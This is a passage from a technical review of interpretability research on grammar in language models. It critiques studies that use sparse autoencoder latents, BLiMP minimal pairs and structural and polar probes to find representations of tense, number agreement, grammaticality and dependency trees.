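| Past tense | 100 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 | 8.3 |
| Linking verbs | 92.4 | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 | 22.9 |
| Simile | 92.2 | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 98.1 | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 | 46.9 |

The past-tense latent has a perfect detection score, but changing it had little more measured effect on the output than changing random latents. Jing and colleagues say that every phenomenon they intervened on showed clear causality, which is too strong a claim for the past tense. They report 50 trials per condition, so enhancement succeeded in 6 trials, compared with 2 for random latents, and ablation succeeded in 24, compared with 22. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. There may have been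 only 25 trials per condition, since every rate they report is a multiple of 4 percent.

The detection test is also more lenient than the scores suggest. The researchers chose the latents using the same sentences on which they scored them, and they ignored activations below a fifth of a latent's maximum. They also scored detection by sentence, so a latent could score 100 while missing some of the past-tense verbs in a sentence with several.

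The judge may have understated how much the latents control the output, because the researchers defined prominence to include accuracy and fit with the context as well as frequency. When they enhanced the past-tense latent, the model produced more past-tense verbs, such as *asked*, *had* and *told*, but the text was incoherent. A part-of-speech tagger could have counted the verbs without judging the quality of the writing.

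Like the random-latent test by Bondielli and colleagues, the ablation control is weak because randomly chosen latents are rarely active. In these SAEs, 128 of more than 259,000 latents are active per token, so even a set of 50 random latents would include an active one on only about one token in 40.

Jing and colleagues suggest that ablation had little effect because other latents compensate. Their follow-up gives this little support, at least within a layer. They found four latents each for simile and politeness at layer 26 and changed up to four at once, but the effect relative to random latents hardly grew. The FIC formula also counts an effect opposite to the intended one as positive, at half its size, so the simile latent has a positive score even though ablating it did slightly worse than ablating random latents.

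The evidence for the linking-verb latent is better, at least for enhancement. When the researchers enhanced it, the model described an ideal room in two sentences that both contained *should be*. However, a latent for just the word *be* could have the same effect. Counting other linking verbs in the output, such as *seem* and *become*, would help distinguish the two.

The later version, *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025), extends the search to 99 English and 46 Chinese phenomena, with 50 sentence pairs for each. For English, the average FRC is 0.75 for morphology and 0.82 for syntax. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because PS now measures how often adding the phenomenon turns on a latent that was off. The new version also checks whether latents respond to related phenomena. The past-tense latent fired on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of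 the sentences testing the suffixes *-er*, *-ing*, *-less* and *-ness*. An intransitive-verb latent fired on 74 of its 80 sentences and on none with transitive, linking or modal verbs. But the intervention results are the same as before, so the larger search adds no causal evidence for the new phenomena.

### Latents shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for latents that represent number, gender, tense and similar categories across many languages. They did so because a latent that only covered a list of English plurals would not work in French or Turkish. They trained SAEs on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, a mostly English model, and of Aya 23 8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

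They trained a probe for each combination of category and language, using Universal Dependencies treebanks for those 23 languages. Each probe takes the sum of the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, so it can detect that the sentence contains a past-tense verb but not which word that is. They then estimated how much each latent influences the probe, using a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues describe in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025). Hanna and Mueller used the same kind of slope-based estimate, but applied it to the model's next-word preference instead of a probe's output.

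For each probe, Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 most influential latents and compared the lists across languages. Up to 50 percent of the latents on either of two languages' lists were on both, which means the lists shared about 21 of their 32 latents. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. The results were similar in both models, so even mostly English training can produce shared latents.

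Ablating all the latents shared by at least two languages lowered average probe accuracy in Llama 3 8B to 61 percent, which the researchers describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64 percent, so a small set of latents carries most of the information the probes use. These results don't show that the model itself uses those latents, because the probes are not part of the model. The researchers had also selected the latents for their influence on the probes, so some loss of accuracy was almost guaranteed.

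The latents are also not fully specific to one category. The sets of latents for different grammatical values overlapped by 13.9 percent on average. The sets for masculine and singular overlapped by 40.6 percent, probably because many languages mark gender and number with a single ending.

Jing and colleagues found less sharing between Chinese and English. The overlap was lower for morphology and syntax than for meaning and politeness. Chinese has little inflection, so the two studies' results may differ because they compared different kinds of grammar.

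The translation experiment is a better test of whether the latents affect the model's output. Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama 3 8B translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they changed one latent, for instance to turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one. They set the latent to a multiple of its highest observed value, only at the last token before each new word. They then ran the translations through the unedited model and checked whether the probe's label had changed. They used 64 examples for each setting.

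Changing a single latent was often enough to change the category, and the probes for other categories rarely changed their labels. Some categories, however, often needed more than one latent. The multiple needed adjustment for each category and language, and some interventions produced nonsense, such as endless repetition of one token. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some latents with a large effect on the probes had little effect on what the model wrote, as in the past-tense result of Jing and colleagues. A failure to steer doesn't show that the model lacks the category, because *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do.

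### Number agreement

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, comes closer to testing what a model ordinarily does, because its main experiments give latents only values that they take naturally. The experiments use pairs of sentence openings, such as *The man in the park* and *The men in the park*, and copy a latent's value at the noun from one to the other. The output measure compares the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs, with more weight on verbs that are likely in the context. This prevents a latent that affects only *is* and *are* from looking like a general number latent.

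If B is the model's preference for singular verbs, the strength of a latent is

strength = (B after the swap − B before) / (B for the other sentence − B before).

It is 0 if the swap does nothing and 1 if the swap has the same effect as changing the noun itself. The study tested Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the strengths of the latent with the largest overall effect in each model's token embeddings:

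| Model | Opening | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | *The man in the park* | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | *The man that the dog sees* | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | *The man that the dog* | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B | *The man in the park* | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | *The man that the dog sees* | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | *The man that the dog* | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *The man in the park* | 0.33 | 0.67 |
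| | *The man that the dog sees* | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | *The man that the dog* | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In the last opening for each model, the verb has to agree with *dog*, so the swap takes place there.

The results for Llama and Gemma are close to one latent per category, because the same latent has the largest effect in all three kinds of sentence. In Pythia, eight latents have an effect, and they divide plurals by meaning. One responds most to people (*women*, *engineers*), another to objects (*lamps*, *buckets*), and a third to art, religion and communication (*angels*, *novels*). Feature splitting predicts the opposite pattern, since the larger models had larger dictionaries. But Pythia's dictionary has 16 latents per embedding dimension and Llama's has 8, which could explain some of the difference.

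Nearly all the noun latents that affected agreement were active on plurals. In the embeddings of the three models, the study found only one that was active on singulars. It concludes that these models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default, whereas Universal Dependencies labels both explicitly. But the asymmetry could come from the SAE's sparsity rather than from the language model. An SAE can represent a two-way choice with one latent that is either on or off, and that latent is active less often if it marks the rarer value, which here is the plural.

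The study also shows that successful steering can be misleading. One latent in Pythia 70M strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers raised its value at the end of openings such as *The dogs that the cat sees*. Without this intervention, though, its value there depended on whether *cat* was singular or plural, even though the next verb has to agree with *dogs*. Later layers respond to the latent, but the model doesn't use it for this kind of agreement. Catching such cases requires checking that a latent's natural values vary across sentences as its supposed role requires.

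Another latent helps explain Pythia's agreement errors. When the first noun is plural, the model copies a signal for plural verbs onto the tokens that follow, including those in a relative clause. In *The boys that the mother*, this signal interferes with predicting the singular verb that should follow *mother*. Removing the latent at *mother* made singular verbs more likely.

These results depend on how a latent's meaning is defined. The study takes a behaviorist view, in which a latent's meaning consists of the prompts that activate it and the changes in output it causes. A treebank defines a category from the text alone. On the behaviorist view, a latent that fires on every plural noun but never changes the output would not mean "plural", however well it matched the annotation. The conclusion also depends on which outputs the researchers examine, since a plural latent with no effect on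 verbs might still affect whether the model later writes *it* or *they*.

Searching by slope can also miss latents. In one type of sentence, the researchers found only one of three plural latents this way, but full swaps showed that the other two also had strong effects. Slopes also missed important latents in the embeddings of Gemma and Llama, so the researchers tested every latent there. Brinkmann and colleagues averaged slopes over several steps, which is more accurate, but a list based on slopes may still be incomplete.

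The researchers also looked for a latent that marks the relation between subject and verb. They expected to find it in the vectors that determine where an attention head attends, and chose a head that carries much of the plural signal from the subject to the end of the opening. When they ablated the 1,024 latents for these vectors one at a time, 11.0 percent cut the signal by more than half, compared with 11.6 percent of random directions. The SAE therefore isolated the grammatical number that the head carries, but not the subject-verb relation that determines where it attends.

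### Intervention strength

Comparisons between categories are fair only if the interventions are equally strong, and a fixed value doesn't ensure that. Jing and colleagues set every enhanced latent to 10. *LinguaLens* reports an average maximum activation of 0.35 for English morphology latents at layer 8 and 2.03 for English pragmatics latents at layer 30. By these averages, 10 is about 29 times the typical maximum for the past-tense latent, which is at layer 8, and about 5 times the typical maximum for the politeness latent, which is at layer 31. This may be why the past-tense intervention produced incoherent text, and it makes the gap between FIC scores of 8.3 and 46.9 hard to interpret.

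Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, studied interventions on latents using subject-verb agreement and the choice between *himself* and *herself*. They selected groups of 6 or 12 latents in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. To push the model toward *are* in a singular sentence, they subtracted the latents' values in that sentence from their values in a plural one, decoded the difference, and added the result to the model's activations.

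They then recalculated the latents' values with a method that reconstructs the activations at least as well, using only latents that were already active. This changes both the direction and the size of the edit. Before comparing the new edit with the original, they scaled it in one of two ways. One gives both edits the same length. The other makes them change the model's next-word probabilities by the same amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

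KL = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w)),

where p(w) is the probability of word w before the edit and q(w) its probability afterwards.

The original edit reversed Llama 3.1 8B's preference between *is* and *are* on 175 of 304 new inputs. With edits of the same length, 11 of these reversals disappeared and one new one appeared. With equal KL, every result stayed the same. Equal KL makes some agreement likely because it is calculated from all the probabilities, including those of *is* and *are*. But when Zhang and colleagues left those two words out of the calculation, only two reversals disappeared, so most of the agreement does not depend on including them. On 24 inputs for *himself* and *herself*, however, matching the length separately at each token, rather than using equal KL, gave results closest to the original.

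They also built edits that differed in direction from the original but had the same length at each token and gave at least as good a reconstruction. In 77 of 478 cases, only one of the two edits reversed the preference. When the edits had equal KL, this happened in only 8 cases. Two equally good reconstructions using the same latents can therefore lead to different conclusions about what those latents do.

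Zhang and colleagues compared different values for the same latents. Comparing past tense with politeness is harder because the latents and layers differ as well. It would help to test each latent at several strengths and compare it with random latents scaled to change the output by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues did not establish that their groups of latents affect only agreement, so their results concern the method more than the categories.

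### Which categories have causal support

The evidence is strongest for number. Swaps at natural values change the verb in three models and several kinds of sentence, and the effect extends to hundreds of verbs. The translation experiment shows that single latents can produce tense and gender in generated text, but it required unusually high values and tuning, so it provides little evidence about what the model does on its own. The garden-path interventions provide some evidence for subject and object latents, mainly in Pythia 70M. The evidence for linking verbs is suggestive and may apply only to the word *be*.

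None of the 17 part-of-speech tags in Universal Dependencies has similar causal support in a natural language. The best causal evidence concerns number, tense and gender, which are narrower categories annotated separately from the tags. This may be partly because they are easier to test. A plural subject requires *are* instead of *is*, but many kinds of word can follow a noun, so no single pair of continuations shows whether the model has treated a word as a noun.

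Words that can be either a noun or a verb, such as *drink*, offer a way around this. Likely continuations include *is* after *the drink* and *water* after *they drink*. Researchers could swap the values of the supposed noun latents at *drink* between the two phrases and check whether the continuations swap too.

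## The search for latents that detect ungrammatical sentences

In *The guitarists knows the song*, a latent for plural nouns should fire on *guitarists*, just as it would in a correct sentence. This is a category latent because it marks what kind of word *guitarists* is. A violation latent would mark that the words together break a rule, so it would fire on *knows* here but not in *The guitarist knows the song*. Treebanks don't label broken rules, so researchers use minimal pairs, like these two sentences, to look for violation latents.

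### BLiMP and MultiBLiMP

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, built the standard English collection, which has 67,000 pairs. Linguists wrote templates for 67 contrasts, and a program filled them with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 to make 1,000 pairs for each. The contrasts belong to twelve phenomena:

| Phenomenon | Acceptable / unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla |
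| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs |
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself |
| Binding (what a pronoun can refer to) | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping |
| Filler-gap dependencies | Brett knew what / that many waiters find |
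| Island effects (limits on moving a phrase) | Which bikes is John fixing / Which is John fixing bikes |
| Negative polarity items (NPIs) | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle |
| Ellipsis | one important book and … a few / one book and … a few important |

A model's score for a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to each word given the words before it. The model is right about a pair if the acceptable sentence scores higher. In 2019, GPT-2 large was right on 81.5 percent of pairs, individual people on 88.6 percent, and a model based on five-word sequences on 61.2 percent.

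Comparing the probabilities of sentences is a good test of grammaticality only within minimal pairs. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) treats a sentence's probability as the result of two hidden variables, the message and whether the writer expressed it grammatically. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical *The moon emerge* than to *The moons emerge*, because people seldom write about several moons. A minimal pair keeps the message nearly constant, so most of the remaining difference in probability comes from grammar.

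According to *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), BLiMP's templates often produce implausible sentences with little variety in structure. Warstadt and colleagues give the example *Sam ran around some glaciers*, and point out that the two sentences in a pair are equally implausible, which keeps the comparison fair. Implausibility is more of a problem in a search for latents, since a latent for odd text could be active on both sentences.

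In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 101 languages, with more than 128,000 pairs for two kinds of subject-verb agreement. They used the arcs in UD treebanks to find subjects and verbs, then replaced one word with a form that doesn't agree. They also used treebank counts to check that the mismatch is an error. In Turkish, for example, plural subjects before the verb take a singular verb 84 percent of the time, so a singular verb there is not a mistake.

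### Three conditions for a violation latent

In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) searched for latents that correspond to Hu and colleagues' grammaticality variable. They used GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models (270M, 1B and 4B) and two Qwen3.5 models (2B and 9B), with SAEs at four depths in each. They counted thirteen BLiMP phenomena because they separated S-selection (restrictions such as a verb's need for an animate subject) from argument structure.

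For each latent j, they computed a sensitivity score:

Φⱼ = average over all pairs and tokens of (zⱼ in the bad sentence − zⱼ in the good one).

They then ablated the highest-scoring latents at one layer (15 in GPT-2) and measured the change in each sentence's log-probability. As a control, they ablated the same number of random latents with nonzero scores, which excluded latents that never fired on these sentences.

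If the chosen latents detect violations, three things should be true at the same layer:

1. Ablating them makes bad sentences more probable, and does so more than ablating random latents.
2. Good sentences stay the same, meaning that their log-probability changes by less than 0.05 and not significantly differently from the control.
3. The ablation affects bad sentences more than good ones.

The table shows how many of the thirteen phenomena met each condition on at least one layer, counting only results that also passed the statistical test.

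| Model | Bad more probable | Good unchanged | Bad affected more | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Bad sentences became more probable in 59 of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon, but all three conditions held in only one. Hardy and Padó found no latent shared by all the phenomena. They conclude that information about violations exists in these models but that their method can't separate it from general information about the sentence.

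### What the GPT-2 figures show

For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, ablating the chosen latents at layer 10 raised the log-probability of bad sentences by 0.26 and of good sentences by 0.23, making them about 30 and 26 percent more probable, respectively. Ablating random latents lowered both probabilities by about 2 percent. The chosen latents clearly affect the model's predictions, but nearly nine tenths of the effect is the same whether or not the verb agrees. A latent for odd or unexpected text would behave this way if it fired on most BLiMP sentences and slightly more on the ungrammatical ones.

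The ablation did affect bad sentences a little more, yet Hardy and Padó count this case as a failure on that condition too. The reason is their formula. Instead of comparing the two changes, it subtracts the good sentence's log-probability after ablation from the bad sentence's, and requires the result to be above zero. An ablation therefore passes only if the model ends up preferring the bad sentences on average, whatever it preferred before. The preference before ablation can be worked out from the published figures:

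| Phenomenon | Change, bad | Change, good | Bad − good before | Bad − good after | Marked as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.15 | −0.12 | fail |
| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 | −0.66 | −0.52 | fail |
| Filler-gap dependencies | +0.59 | +0.20 | −0.08 | +0.31 | pass |
| NPIs | +0.25 | +0.17 | +3.82 | +3.90 | pass |
| Island effects | −0.80 | −0.73 | +0.07 | +0.00 | pass |

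Only the filler-gap result is a real reversal. NPIs pass because the model already favored the bad sentences, and island effects pass even though the ablation hurt bad sentences more than good ones. Comparing the changes directly shows that bad sentences gained relative to good ones in twelve of the thirteen phenomena, and by more than when random latents were ablated. Some of these gains are tiny, and Hardy and Padó don't test them for significance.

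The starting preferences are also strange. They imply that GPT-2 favors the ungrammatical sentence on average in at least seven phenomena, although it picks the grammatical one in 80 percent of all pairs. A few pairs with very large differences could explain this, as could a mistake in the calculation or reconstruction error, since the baseline also runs through the SAE.

The negative result therefore rests mainly on the requirement that grammatical sentences stay the same. None of the thirteen phenomena meets it at the layers Hardy and Padó report in detail for GPT-2. In ten of them, the change is larger than 0.05. The other three fail only because the change differs significantly from the control, and for irregular forms it is smaller than the control's (0.016 against 0.029). Ablating only the top latent didn't solve the problem, so grouping a good latent with bad ones can't be the only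 cause.

### How the search could miss a violation latent

Averaging over all tokens can hide a local signal. In an eight-token sentence, a latent that fires only on the wrong word, with a value of 4, gets the same score of 0.5 as a latent that is 0.5 higher on every token. The score is also biased toward latents with generally large values.

A more basic problem is that the model processes words from left to right. In *These casseroles disgusts Kayla*, it assigns a probability to *disgusts* at *casseroles*, before processing the verb. The grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are identical up to that point, so every latent has the same value in both and contributes nothing to the score. The search therefore misses the latents at *casseroles* that make *disgusts* improbable. A violation latent that fires on *disgusts* can affect only the probabilities of later words. For pairs like this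 one, the experiment tests whether the model assigns a lower probability to the rest of the sentence after an error, not how it recognizes the error.

The score can also select latents unrelated to violations. If the bad sentences contain *ever* where the good ones contain *clearly*, a latent for the word *ever* will score highly.

Hardy and Padó suggest that absorption may have split a violation latent into narrower ones. That is possible, but the Gemma SAEs did no better, even though they are Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce absorption. An SAE is also less likely to form such a latent if its training text contains few errors.

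While checking dataset labels, Kantamneni and colleagues came across a latent for ungrammatical sentences in an SAE with a million latents. It may be a general violation latent. It had an AUC of 0.76 on CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications labelled as acceptable or not. They looked at its value only on the last token. They also didn't ablate it, so it is unclear whether it affects the model's predictions.

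### Evidence that models encode grammaticality

Work on raw activations makes it less likely that the models lack this information. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) averages the activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and uses the difference between the two averages as a probe. This method is much like the sensitivity score, but it gives one direction in activation space instead of a list of latents, and it uses a chosen position instead of every token.

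They fitted the probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It beat probes fitted to shuffled labels on 13 percent of the 67 contrasts in the smallest of 25 models and on 94 percent in Qwen3 14B. Probes fitted to one phenomenon often worked on others. In a separate test of position, the signal was absent just before the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical, but present at that word and at the final punctuation mark. A search restricted to those two positions might find latents that an average over all tokens misses.

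The direction captures more than a sentence's probability. When Li and Kim fitted some probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. But average accuracy on English was only about 67 percent in the five strongest models, where guessing would give 50. A direction this weak may contribute too little to the activations for an SAE to learn a latent for it.

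*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on ordinary sentences and copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probe separated BLiMP's grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than probability did, and its scores correlated only weakly with probability (0.23 to 0.31). It still worked well with about ten coordinates chosen from all layers. Random sets of ten did worse but carried some of the signal. If so many parts of the model contain the information, ablating a few latents at one layer may leave most of it intact.

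Interventions across many layers have larger effects. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) identified the 1 percent of residual-stream coordinates that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for each contrast. Ablating them lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random coordinates. The drop varied widely, from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another.

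Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, zeroed only the negative inputs of about 1 percent of the neurons in each layer. BLiMP accuracy dropped sharply, and small losses accumulated from layer to layer. As a control, they zeroed the negative inputs of enough other neurons, 20 to 50 percent of each layer, to damage general word prediction equally, and grammatical accuracy stayed largely intact. This control is better than a random set of equal size because it matches the damage to general prediction. Hardy and Padó could use a similar one to tell violation latents from latents for general fluency.

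Kryvosheieva and colleagues' results also suggest looking for narrower detectors, since there could be a latent for agreement errors even if there is none for errors in general. No coordinate was in the top 1 percent for all 67 contrasts. The three kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 percent of their top coordinates with one another, but only 6 to 8 percent with other phenomena.

### Why category latents could exist without violation latents

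A model can prefer grammatical sentences without having a latent that detects violations. If a latent at *casseroles* marks a plural subject and later layers respond by making *disgust* more probable than *disgusts*, the ungrammatical sentence gets a lower score even though nothing has detected an error. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* swaps plural latents and shows that category latents influence verbs in this way. Hu and colleagues' grammaticality variable is part of a description of how sentences are generated, and a model can learn the resulting probabilities without having a unit for that variable. The probes show that models encode something like grammaticality, but neither probing study tested whether the models use it.

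Hardy and Padó's search would also tend to miss category latents. Suppose the plural verb is in the ungrammatical sentence in half of the agreement pairs and in the grammatical sentence in the other half. A perfect latent for plural verbs would fire equally often on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so its sensitivity score would be about zero. A dictionary could therefore have a latent for every UD tag and relation and still fail all three conditions. Conversely, a dictionary with no single latent for nouns or subjects could still have one that detects agreement errors.

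Researchers could run both kinds of test on MultiBLiMP, because its original sentences come with UD annotation. They could score latents against the tags and relations in the correct sentences, then check which latents' activations change when the verb no longer agrees.

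## Syntactic trees as geometry and as sparse directions

A latent takes in one word's vector at a time, so it cannot fire on the distance between two words' vectors. An older line of research looks for dependency trees in those distances rather than for a unit that represents subjects or determiners.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B that makes

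‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

hold for every pair of words in a sentence. Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the model's activations at the two words, and d(i, j) is the number of arcs on the path between them in the dependency tree. In *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*, the word *store* is next to *was* but four arcs away from it, while *chef* is one arc away. Training adjusts B to minimize the average difference between the two sides over an annotated corpus, and the same B has to work for every sentence.

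If the distances were exact, an arc would connect each pair of words at distance 1. Because they are approximate, researchers take the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the share of the treebank's arcs that appear among these links, regardless of the arcs' labels or which word is the head. To identify the head, Hewitt and Manning fitted another matrix under which a vector's squared length approximates the word's depth in the tree, so that the deeper of two connected words is the dependent.

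They found such matrices for BERT and ELMo, but not for baselines such as word vectors without context. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the same work, cautions that a probe shows only that a model encodes trees in a form the probe can extract.

The formula squares the distance because plain distances cannot always match those in a tree. A verb with three dependents needs each of them at distance 1 from the verb and at distance 2 from the other two. With plain distances, two dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the verb, which leaves no place for the third. With squared distances, each dependent can lie in its own perpendicular direction, and the squared distance between any two is 1 + 1 = 2. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) accordingly describes the square as natural for trees.

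### One sentence stored in two ways

Suppose the probe places *knew*, the root of *The guitarist knew the song*, at the origin. Each arc gets a unit vector, and each word's position is the sum of the vectors on its path from the root. The arcs can all have their own perpendicular vectors, or arcs with the same label can share a vector, as they would if a fixed dictionary had one latent per relation.

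| Word | Arcs from the root | Own directions | Shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| knew | none | 0 | 0 |
| guitarist | nsubj | s | s |
| The | nsubj, det | s + d₁ | s + d |
| song | obj | o | o |
| the | obj, det | o + d₂ | o + d |

If the two determiners have separate directions, the difference between their vectors is s + d₁ − o − d₂, whose squared length of 4 matches the four arcs between them. If they share a direction d, it cancels and leaves s − o, so the squared distance falls to 2.

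The version with separate directions stores which word is attached to which, but not the labels. The squared lengths give the depths (0 for *knew*, 1 for *guitarist*, 2 for *The*). Rotating all the directions leaves every distance unchanged, so the distances do not determine which direction belongs to the subject. The directions could also differ from one sentence to the next, and then no fixed dictionary would contain them.

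The shared version stores labels in a form an SAE could find. The code for *The* has two active latents, one for nsubj and one for det, which together mean "determiner of a subject". In this example, the shared version gets only one of the ten pairwise distances wrong, and the minimum spanning tree is still correct.

Longer sentences cause more problems. In *The guitarist said the singer knew the song*, with *said* at the origin and c for the complement clause, *guitarist* is at s, *knew* is at c and *singer* is at c + s. The two subjects are three arcs apart, but their squared distance is 1, the same as for a real arc. The four words form a square, and the distances don't show which side is not an arc. In *the famous old song*, both adjectives are at the same point.

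Narrower latents would fix some of this. If determiners of subjects and determiners of objects had separate latents, the distance between *The* and *the* would return to 4. But the dictionary would then need a latent for each path of labels, not just for each label. With the 37 relations of Universal Dependencies, there are 1,369 possible paths of two labels and 50,653 of three, although many never occur.

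Left-to-right models have a further problem under either version. If the sentence continues as *The guitarist knew the song was too long*, the UD path between *knew* and *song* has two arcs instead of one. The model gives those two words the same vectors with or without the continuation, so the distance between them cannot be right in both sentences. The vector at *long* could still lie close enough to both for the spanning tree to be correct.

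### The polar probe

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added labels and heads to the structural probe. Their polar probe also uses a single matrix B. Squared distance still indicates whether an arc connects two words, and the direction of B(xᵢ − xⱼ) now indicates its label. For each relation c, they average the difference vectors of its training arcs to get a typical vector V_c. The predicted label is the one that maximizes

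|cos(B(xᵢ − xⱼ), V_c)|,

and the sign of that cosine determines which word is the head.

Training combines the structural probe's loss with a term that pushes the cosine between two arcs toward 1 if they have the same label and toward 0 otherwise. These two goals conflict in the worked example. If the two determiner arcs have length 1 and a cosine of q, the squared distance between *The* and *the* is 4 − 2q. The structural term is lowest at q = 0 and the label term at q = 1.

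Diego-Simón and colleagues nevertheless found that the polar probe recovered as many unlabelled arcs as the structural probe. In the example, the spanning tree was still correct despite the wrong distance, which may explain this result. Equal scores on unlabelled arcs therefore don't show that the distances stayed accurate.

They trained the probes on an English UD treebank, using layer 16 of three models. By comparing the directions of pairs of arcs, the polar probe distinguished same-label from different-label pairs with an AUC of 95 percent, compared with 74 percent for the structural probe and 80 percent for the raw activations. They think the raw activations score this high because words cluster by part of speech, which narrows down the possible relations. A polar probe on a model with random weights scored 50 percent, which is chance.

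A stricter score counts an arc only if the probe correctly identifies the two words it connects, which of them is the head, and the label. The polar probe scored 70.2 percent on BERT-large, 62.9 on Llama 2 7B and 60.6 on Mistral 7B. Left-to-right processing in Llama and Mistral could explain their lower scores if it makes some distances impossible to get right, but the models also differ from BERT in other ways.

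In Llama 2 7B, the probe worked best when B mapped the 4,096-dimensional activations to 128 dimensions, so the relations take up a fairly small part of the activation space. But 128 SAE latents wouldn't necessarily represent them, because the probe's directions are fitted to treebank labels, whereas an SAE's directions must also help reconstruct everything else in the activations.

### Which arcs the probes recover

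Accuracy varies widely between arcs, which average scores don't show. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tested both probes on treebank text and on 80,000 sentences from simple templates. Accuracy fell as the distance between the two words grew. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was also lower for arcs deep in the tree. The predictability of the words made little difference, which is some evidence that the probes don't just detect common word combinations.

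The polar probe often made errors when a noun other than the subject came right before the verb. In sentences like *The mouse by the cat moves*, it tended to attach the verb to *cat* as well as to *mouse*. It made more errors when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and still more when the verb had the wrong form. Some of these errors could come from the language model itself. In the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found in Pythia 1B, an attention head copies the subject's number to the last noun before the verb, which might make that noun resemble a subject. Both probes still recovered arcs far better than a baseline that used only word distance.

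In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (August 2026), Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues trained structural probes on five models and broke the results down by dependency relation. They used the Penn Treebank with an older set of dependency labels. At each model's best layer, the probes recovered between 76 percent (ModernBERT) and 82 percent (BERT-base) of arcs. Fixed expressions such as *as well as* and the auxiliaries of passive verbs were among the easiest relations to recover. Adverbial clauses, as in *the cookies burned because I forgot them*, were among the hardest. The probes generally recovered objects better than subjects.

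Frequency explained little of this. Two other properties mattered more: how far apart the words usually are, and how varied the heads are. Vigneaux and colleagues measured variety as

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ Σ Z(x, y) p(y),

where the outer sum runs over the relation's head words x and the inner one over its head words y. p(x) is the share of the relation's arcs with head x, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of the two words' vectors, from 0 to 1. A relation with two equally common heads has H = 1 if the heads are unrelated, 0.42 if their similarity is 0.5, and 0 if their vectors point in the same direction.

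For BERT-base, a regression on H and on the mean and spread of the logarithm of distance explained 74 percent of the variation in accuracy among 42 relations. According to the coefficients, accuracy falls by about 17 percentage points when the typical distance doubles and by about 8 with each additional unit of H. Variety among the dependents had no comparable effect. The pattern was similar in all five models, but it disappeared in a model that other researchers had trained on shuffled sentences, where the probe recovered only 9 percent of arcs.

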